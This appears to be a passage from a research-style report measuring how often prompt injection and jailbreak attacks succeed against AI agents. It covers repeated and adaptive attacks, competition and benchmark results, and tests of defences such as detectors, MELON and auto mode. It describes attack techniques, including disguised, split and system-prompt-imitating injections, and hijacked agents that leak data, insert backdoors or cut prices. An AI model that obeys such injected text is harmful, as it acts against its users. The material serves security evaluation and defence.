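where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means many very hard requests and a slow climb. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline.

Their data also showed that the ranking of two attacks after one attempt can reverse after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text did worse than a rival method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. If a buyer ranks two models by their single-attempt attack success rates, that ranking could also reverse after more attempts.

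Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law. In tests on five small open-weight models, the exponent rose as attempts increased, so the hardest prompts were jailbroken in somewhat fewer attempts than a fixed exponent would predict. The disagreement matters most for forecasts far beyond the measured range. All these jailbreak studies used independent attempts, so their curves may not describe an attacker who learns from failures.

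### Claude Opus 5 within 200 attempts

Anthropic's July 2026 coding test of Claude Opus 5 used Shade, an adaptive attacker also made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against the model with extended thinking on and no safeguards, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Shade succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts, or 0.56%, and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would be expected to break 67.5% of them (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), or 27 scenarios. The successes were instead concentrated in fewer scenarios, with an average of between three and four in each broken one.

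Successful attacks were even more concentrated when the same model operated a computer through its screen. The success rate per attempt was almost identical, at 0.54%, but all the successes came from one of 14 scenarios, in which about 15 of 200 attempts worked. A developer whose product resembled that scenario would face a success rate of about 7.5%, more than ten times the published average.

As with Opus 4.5, the scenarios that survived aren't necessarily safe. If attempts are independent, a scenario with a true success probability of 1.5% per attempt still has about a 5% chance of surviving 200 attempts. So 200 failures rule out a much higher rate with reasonable confidence, but the true rate could still be high enough to matter to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

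The gap between 27 and 13 may arise because the scenarios differ in difficulty or because the attempts within a scenario aren't independent. Shade had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. If many of its 200 attempts were variations on a few ideas, they would tend to succeed or fail together, which would also concentrate the successes. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

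*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends reporting how varied the attempts were, confidence intervals, and whether the attacker stopped after the first success. It also advises testers to fix the values of *k*, the number of attempts, in advance and report results for each value, so that they can't choose a flattering one afterwards.

### Why an unchanged payload is worth repeating

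Repeating an identical attack can improve an attacker's odds because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose that after the stranger's email, the mail assistant's model has a 97% chance of starting a summary and a 3% chance of starting a search for private messages. If every such search leads to a successful attack, one email has a 3% chance of working, and 30 identical emails have a 60% chance of working at least once. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

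In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affect attack success. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich researchers in which an agent has tools for email, banking, travel and team chat. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and sending a ransom demand. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

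If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, each would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. About a fifth failed every time, probably because the model's chance of following them was close to zero. Repetition helped only with attacks that worked some of the time.

New wording made a larger difference. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart used some of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Much more resistant models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI later helped to analyse the competition with 13 models, in which human attackers could keep revising their attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes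 such competitions as a better way to find out how defences would hold up against real adversaries.

Repetition also reveals failures without any clever attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested models by sending each plain harmful request 100 times at the standard temperature. Single responses were rarely harmful, but in a manual check of 50 requests, the success rate within 100 attempts was about 42%.

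### Repeating a payload or changing it

An attacker who doesn't know which wording will work usually does better by varying the payload than by resending it. Suppose one payload in ten works half the time in a given scenario and the others never work. With a randomly chosen payload, each attempt has a 5% chance of success under either strategy. An attacker who picks one payload and sends it 20 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because the attack succeeds only if that payload is the one that works. An attacker who picks again at random before each of the 20 attempts has a 64% chance. The concavity argument about differences between scenarios also applies to these differences between payloads.

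The competition data suggest that real payloads differ in this way. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed, which shows how much success depends on random sampling. But at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, even though only a small percentage of all attempts against these models had succeeded. The difficult part was finding the right wording, and an attacker who had found it could resend it with a good chance of success.

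Biroli's model separates luck in the choice of prompt variation from luck in the response, with an attacker trying *N* variations and requesting *M* responses to each. Earlier jailbreak research had found little benefit in requesting several responses to the same variation. Biroli found that doing so can sometimes use an attacker's computing budget more efficiently, so a mix of repetition and variation may work best.

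### When another attempt adds nothing

If the software always picks the most likely token, an unchanged payload in an unchanged conversation should produce the same response every time. Commercial services are rarely that consistent, because small differences in how their computers process requests can change the output. The surrounding content, such as an inbox, also changes from day to day. But the lower the temperature, the less an attacker gains from simple repetition. A filter that recognises a payload has a similar effect, because it will block later copies as reliably as the first, so the attacker has to change the wording.

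Some goals are out of reach however the attacker words the payload. If the mail assistant cannot send data out of the mailbox, or its harness blocks every message to an outside address, *p* is zero for forwarding private mail, and 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ stays zero however many attempts the attacker makes. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared defences against a simulated attacker who had up to 25 attempts. The attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on prompts or a language-model detector, but succeeded in only 8% of cases against a program that limited the agent to actions the user's task required. The researchers had assumed that the prompt-based defences would weaken with each attempt, which partly explains the contrast.

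An attacker may also get only one attempt. If the assistant reads each email once and its owner blocks the sender after the first strange message, the figure for 200 attempts exaggerates the danger. Anthropic says of its own tests that repeated attempts make detection more likely and that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact application they are targeting. But an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim can send one email to 200 people, and each recipient sees what looks like a first attempt.

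## How often do attacks still succeed against the best-defended models?

In September 2026, Anthropic published two very different results for Claude Fable 5.1. On Gray Swan's current benchmark of indirect prompt injections, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 1.0% of the time. In a coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attack worked in 31 of 40 scenarios. Both results are in the model's system card, the test results a developer publishes with a new model.

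### Two results for one model

The benchmark replays 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan ran about 7,100 trials against Fable 5.1, and the attack succeeded in five. Most of the remaining weakness was in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. With so few successes, these percentages could change noticeably in a repeat test.

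The coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, which made 200 attempts at each scenario. Most of the difference arose because Fable 5.1's classifiers diverted so many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, that it produced 95% of the valid responses, though an adaptive attacker should also do better than a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic added the classifiers to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1, and they divert requests that appear related to hacking or biological weapons. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

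A protection against misuse therefore made prompt injection easier. The 369 failed attacks suggest that Fable 5.1 alone would do much better, but they are consistent with a true success rate of about 0.8%, and the attacks that the classifiers let through may have been milder.

Results for two other models support this explanation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July without the diversion, Shade broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. In the September test, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, and Shade broke 27. Claude Sonnet 5 had no requests diverted in September, and Shade broke 7 scenarios both times. The diversion made no such difference on the benchmark, where attacks succeeded once in 1,653 trials when Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5.1. The older model was therefore highly resistant to the benchmark's fixed set of attacks but fairly weak against Shade.

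When Anthropic switched on its probes, Shade succeeded less often against Fable 5.1, in 2.05% of attempts and 18 of 40 scenarios. These results are closer to what a user of Anthropic's coding product would face, though that product now also checks the model's tool calls by default.

Anthropic has released two more models since then. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the Fable 5.1 figures describe a superseded model.

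### The Gray Swan competition

The benchmark grew out of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and its sponsors were the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, some of which had models in the competition. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website gave the models random names that differed from person to person.

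The organisers designed 41 scenarios: 18 for agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents operating a computer. In each, the attacker controlled a single piece of outside content, such as a product review or a comment in a code repository, and tried to make the agent take a harmful action that resembled its real task. For example, the attacker might try to make an agent fixing a bug insert a backdoor, which is harder to spot than a coding agent suddenly sending email.

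Most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, because the organisers reasoned that users usually read only an agent's final reply, even when the full record of its tool calls is available. In 32 scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and a language model checked the reply. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model. The language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and a reply had to score above 7 on every criterion to pass.

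Concealment lowered the published rates more for some models than for others. When Claude Opus 4.5 took a harmful action, its reply passed the second check about 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5's published success rate of 0.5% therefore means that it took harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts, still far below Gemini's 16%.

The published attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants successfully attacked in every scenario. Anthropic's two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Gemini's rate was high largely because of computer use, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

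More capable models weren't reliably safer. The researchers found that attack success rates correlated only weakly with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (*r* = −0.31), and with so few models the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A model's developer predicted attack success better, since the Claude and GPT models all had low rates. The researchers concluded that training methods matter more than general ability.

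For every model, the number of successful attacks rose at a roughly steady rate as attempts accumulated, with no sign of levelling off. Participants could reuse an attack that had already worked, so this doesn't mean they kept finding new weaknesses at a steady pace. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so a competition with different entrants might have given different rates.

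The models in this competition date from 2025, and most ran with extended thinking off so they could be compared with models that lack it. When the researchers later tested Kimi K2 both ways, it did somewhat better with thinking on. The competition's success rates are therefore a poor guide to the newest models, but its attacks show how a weakness in one model can become a problem for others.

### How attacks carry over between models

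Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. More than half succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. The success rate against the newer Gemini 3 Pro was 16%, about a third of its predecessor's.

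Attacks found on the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, worked on weaker models far more often than the reverse. The 44 attacks in this set that participants found by breaking Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that weak models are vulnerable to simple tricks that stronger ones have learned to ignore, while an attack that beats a strong model exploits something more basic about how models follow instructions. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and these attacks may have transferred well because the participants who broke Opus 4.5 were the most skilled.

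A payload that works on the most resistant model has a good chance of working on whatever model a company uses, even if the attacker doesn't know which model reads the company's email. Using an unusual model therefore gives a developer limited protection. Because attacks can transfer this way, the researchers published only 95 of them, all found on Qwen and none effective against any commercial model with private weights. They gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes.

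Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. A group of 63 nearly identical texts from one participant presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. These texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Broad strategies mattered less than such details of wording. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

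### Why the old benchmark was retired

Developers previously relied on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks from an earlier competition. Anthropic stopped using it in June 2026. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so ART could no longer distinguish between them. The benchmark also had no scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through its screen.

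The scores may have reached that level partly because the companies had already trained against similar attacks. Organisers share competition results with the companies to help them improve their models.

The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI companies. It consists of attacks submitted to Gray Swan's competitions, with duplicates removed and only those that work on many models kept. Gray Swan holds new competitions regularly, so it can replace attacks as they become outdated.

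A new set of attacks changes the scores even when the models stay the same. The table shows attack success within 15 attempts on two versions of the benchmark. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The September figures use 1,804 attacks for the Claude and Gemini models and 1,810 for the GPT models.

| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
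| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they share a row.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has two published rates, 20.0% and 27.0%, because testers used different sets of attacks. The larger set raises the rate only if the added attacks work better or the added scenarios are easier to break. The number of attacks doesn't by itself explain the increase, because both sets average at least 40 attacks per scenario and the measure allows the attacker 15 attempts either way. The September tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5 also included the diversion to older models, but this had little effect on Fable 5's benchmark results, so the newer attacks and scenarios probably account for most of the increase in both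 models' rates too.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% should be compared with Sol's 27.0%, a large improvement for OpenAI within one generation. Comparing it with Sol's 20.0% would understate the progress. The comparison between Astra and Fable 5.1 is less certain because their sets of 1,810 and 1,804 attacks can't be identical. A difference of six attacks is unlikely to explain the gap between 8.5% and 1.0%, but the choice of scenarios and each model's settings could also matter.

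The models were not all treated alike, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. A model can also be at a disadvantage if an earlier version was a target in the competitions, since participants tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking. Anthropic now leaves the targeted models themselves out of its charts for this reason.

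### Results by release and type of application

Anthropic also tests its models separately in coding, computer use and browser use, and results in one area can improve without improving in the others. The next table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded without safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in browser use.

| Model and month of release in 2026 | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
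|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 0% | 79% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 58% | 50% | 63% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | 20% | 29% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | 18% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 33% | 7% | 9% |

The February figures come from the Opus 4.6 system card, as reported by VentureBeat, and the others from the Opus 5 card, for models with extended thinking on. The coding figures here exclude diverted requests.

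Computer use shows the clearest improvement. In February, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and with safeguards it was still 57.1%. In July, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time. The February test may have been somewhat different, but that probably does not explain such a large drop.

In the coding column, none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in February, but in May Shade broke 23 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8. The model may have become more vulnerable, but the test may also have become harder. VentureBeat described the February environment as constrained, and Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so a later version of Shade has had more training. The Opus 4.6 result does not show that prompt injection in coding agents was ever solved.

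Shade's training could also exaggerate the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If that training included Opus 4.8, Shade's attacks were fitted to that model's particular weaknesses and had no such advantage against Opus 5. The benchmark, which doesn't use Shade, shows a smaller improvement, with the attack success rate within 15 attempts falling from 5.5% to 2.0%.

Mythos 5 was one of the most resistant models in coding but one of the least resistant in browser use, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded. Sonnet 5, released the same month, had nearly the same coding results but a browser rate of 0.93%. A developer building a browser agent would learn almost nothing useful from their coding results.

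### Browser use with and without safeguards

Browser agents are exposed to more hostile text than most agents because anyone can publish a web page. Anthropic tests them in 129 simulated environments, each containing an attack that the model is certain to see, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the environments. In July, Anthropic repeated the test with auto mode, a setting that combines Anthropic's probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded in any environment.

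In this test, auto mode's safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. With auto mode on, attacks that had worked against Mythos 5 in 71 environments worked in none, and attacks that had worked against Opus 4.8 in 81 environments worked in one.

Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is a strong result, but it is compatible with a success rate of about 0.23% per attempt. That rate would be low for one user, but it would mean many successful attacks across millions of page visits.

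A bigger limitation is that the testers did not design the attacks to get past auto mode. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, they developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on later models. The test shows that auto mode stops attacks that fool an unprotected model, which is what most users need from it. An attacker who studied auto mode and looked for text that both of its layers would miss might succeed more often.

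### What other developers publish

In February 2026, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only AI developer to publish prompt injection success rates. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 broke the rates down by type of application, number of attempts and whether safeguards were used, so a company could look up results for a case like its own product.

Outsiders can partly fill the gap, because Gray Swan can attack any publicly available model. In July, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model on the benchmark from a company other than Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%, well above Sol's 20.0%. In September, most models from companies other than Anthropic had rates between 24% and 53%. A customer who chooses a cheaper model may therefore get much weaker protection,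 even from the same company.

All these comparisons appear in Anthropic's system cards, and the company has an interest in the result. The cards also include Anthropic's own worst figures, the 9.26% coding rate and the 29.7% browser rate. But they give only benchmark results for Muse Spark and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so buyers can't tell from them how either model would do after 200 attempts by an adaptive attacker, or how much its developer's safeguards would help.

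### Six thousand failed attempts on an email assistant

In June 2026, participants in a public challenge tried about 6,000 times to attack an email assistant and failed every time. The challenge closely resembles the case of the stranger's email. It also involved many attempts for a single application; in the Gray Swan competition, Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 320 per scenario.

If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would make a success rate above 0.05% improbable. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a public challenge, where many people try the same well-known tricks. The 6,000 emails may have contained only a few hundred different ideas, and the result is little evidence about ideas nobody tried.

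A challenge built around one assistant also tests only one scenario. In the Gray Swan tests, attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios, and it resisted every attempt in the other 24. A challenge built around any one of those 24 would have recorded no successful attacks.

The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers now have little chance against at least one well-defended assistant. An owner could reasonably feel safer letting a similar assistant read their mail, but the result is less reassuring for a company with a million users. The 6,000 failed attacks barely rule out a success rate of 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who sent each user one email would compromise 500 mailboxes.

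## What changes when attackers adapt to their target?

An attacker who can see why an attempt failed and revise the text does far better than one who keeps sending the same text. In an October 2026 test, researchers planted hostile instructions in web pages, most of them copied from real websites, and gave the pages to agents running on seven models. The original instructions succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. After up to 63 revisions per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant model and 95% against the least resistant.

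### How the loop works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides an adaptive attack into four repeated steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the best and update the search. A language model can carry out all four. An attacker targeting the mail assistant might write eight versions of the hostile email and run the assistant on each. Suppose six have no effect, one makes the assistant mention the instruction in its summary, and one makes it search for private messages without forwarding them. The attacker keeps the version that triggered the search, works out why the assistant didn't forward the messages, and writes eight more versions like it.

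The scoring step needs information about what the agent did. If the attacker learns only whether the attack succeeded, all failures look alike and the search is little better than guessing. Researchers therefore often have a second language model read the agent's replies and tool calls, score each attempt from 1 to 10 and explain what went wrong. The attacker must also be able to run the agent many times, preferably from the same starting point.

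A badly chosen score can mislead the search for attacks. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, which puts trusted prompts and untrusted data in separate marked sections, their attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internal calculations. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG, which uses those calculations, with TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and another scores them. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%.

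### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The table shows results for seven of them on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. For the adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new candidate attacks, and the search could query the agent up to 800 times per task.

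| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The adaptive search broke 75% of the tasks against GPT-5 Mini, while the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence. Testing with only the fixed attack would therefore have made the model look secure. The adaptive search needed a median of 58 queries to reach its first success against GPT-5 Mini, and 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence.

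Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched text. Both defenses focus the model on the user's task, so they do little against injected text that presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. Spotlighting did reduce the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but the researchers expect that a larger attack budget would raise it again.

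PromptGuard, Protect AI, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks. Many of the texts that got past them read like ordinary office rules, and a detector strict enough to catch those would also block many harmless messages. The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback, which an outsider might not have.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON flags it. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON. When the researchers described the defence to the attacking model, it wrote texts that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

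Defences built on training also failed. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the attacking model itself according to its scores. This method succeeded in every case they tested, usually by imitating a system prompt. It also bypassed Data Sentinel, which checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a secret word. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

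The researchers did not test CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, because an injection could not change the plan in most of the chosen tasks. They noted that these designs suit a limited range of tasks. The results come from models of 2025 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date for the best current models, but the gap between the fixed and adaptive attacks is a more lasting finding.

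### Human attackers against the same defences

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in every one.

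That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario, whereas the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most human submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks. They lost only time when a submission failed, and they could see how the agent had reacted to it.

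### Adapting attacks on browser agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the October 2026 test, called BrowseSafe-Adapt. The researchers collected injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year, and added some from an earlier benchmark. For each of 1,024 tasks, they built a sandbox containing the page, tools, files, messages and invented private data, and decided in advance what would count as a successful attack.

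The agent first read the page with the original injection. If the attack failed, one language model examined the run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. It worked from an archive of earlier attempts, grouped by strategy and by the part of the goal they had failed to reach. It sometimes went back to the original injection to avoid refining only one idea. The researchers reset the sandbox before each attempt and stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

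The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns divide the adapted attacks by goal. A false answer means the agent's reply alone achieved the attacker's goal. A change of state means the agent had to do something, such as send a message or alter a file.

| Model | Original injection | Adapted | Adapted, false answer | Adapted, change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
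| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared more resistant than Claude Sonnet 5 to the original injections, but Sonnet 5 did far better than either once the attacker could adapt.

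About 70% of the tasks needed only a false answer, which raises the overall rates. The last column matters more for a company worried about leaked or deleted files. In that column, Sonnet 5 failed on only about 23 of roughly 290 tasks. Those figures are also more reliable because the researchers could check the sandbox directly for changes of state. A language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could add up over 64 attempts.

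Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate rose from 4.0% on the first attempt to 78.9% within eight attempts. The next 56 attempts added only about 15 percentage points.

The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. The search broke 284 tasks on all seven models, about 90% of the tasks it broke on Sonnet 5. This suggests that some combinations of page, task and goal are easy to exploit whichever model reads the page. The search attacked each model separately, so the result doesn't show that any single text worked on all seven.

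The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 against fixed injections but did not run the adaptive search on them. The rates in the table are also for agents with no detector screening the pages they read, so they are a poor guide to the newest models inside a well-defended product.

### Better feedback and divided instructions

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures what each part of an adaptive search contributes. The system starts with disguises based on strategies from the Gray Swan competition. After each attempt, a program labels it successful, partially successful, detected or ignored, and a language model uses the label and an explanation to rewrite the injected text.

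The parts of the attack were tested separately on Qwen3.5-27B, in tasks where the attacker wanted a harmful action. The plain instruction never succeeded. Rewriting it raised the success rate to 18.3%, disguising it without rewriting raised the rate to 24.2%, and doing both raised it to 66.7%. Showing the rewriting model its full history of attempts added little in these tasks. In tasks where the agent had to find private data and then send it out, the history raised the rate from 34.4% to 60.2%, probably because it showed the model which steps had already worked.

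The gains on AgentDojo were smaller. Across four Chinese models, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 11.6% to 32.9% of the time, and IterInject succeeded 17.5% to 47.8% of the time. The researchers also reached five of nine goals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but this is weak evidence about Claude because they ran Claude Code's harness with another company's model, MiniMax-M2.1. They also set the harness to approve permission requests automatically.

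Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, used a similar search to find attacks that split the instruction into two incomplete parts, so that no single passage contains all of it. They placed the parts in about 8,000 tokens of other text and added a cue for combining them. The search then revised the parts and the cue, running the agent at most 129 times for each attack.

These attacks succeeded in an average of 61.4% of cases across seven models, compared with 32.8% when the same search kept the instruction in one piece. An earlier method that split the instruction but did not adapt it succeeded in 5.1%. The split instruction never worked without the surrounding text on the four models where the researchers tested this.

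GPT-5.6 Luna was much more resistant than the other models. Attacks on it had a success rate of 8.6%, or 14.8% when the researchers doubled the amount of surrounding text. But the attacks in Gray Swan's fixed benchmark had a success rate of 43.9% against Luna within 15 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, but the results suggest that a fixed set of good attacks written by people can be more dangerous than an automated search.

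### An attacker trained for the purpose

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. In Nasr's study, published nine months earlier, people had done better than the automated search. Training an attacker specifically for the job may explain much of the change, but OpenAI did not report how many attempts each side made. GPT-5.1 was also an old model by then, and OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6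 to resist them.

OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack a real system, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then used the resulting attack on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

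### Can real attackers practise?

Anthropic has argued that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact application they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The adaptive searches can run the agent dozens of times and use each result to revise the attack without alerting anyone, which a stranger emailing the mail assistant usually can't do.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. They assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. This is a sound way to test a claim that a defence works, but it doesn't estimate how often criminals will break into a particular company's assistant. Anthropic also tests under generous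 conditions, giving its internal attacker 100 attempts per environment against the Claude browser extension.

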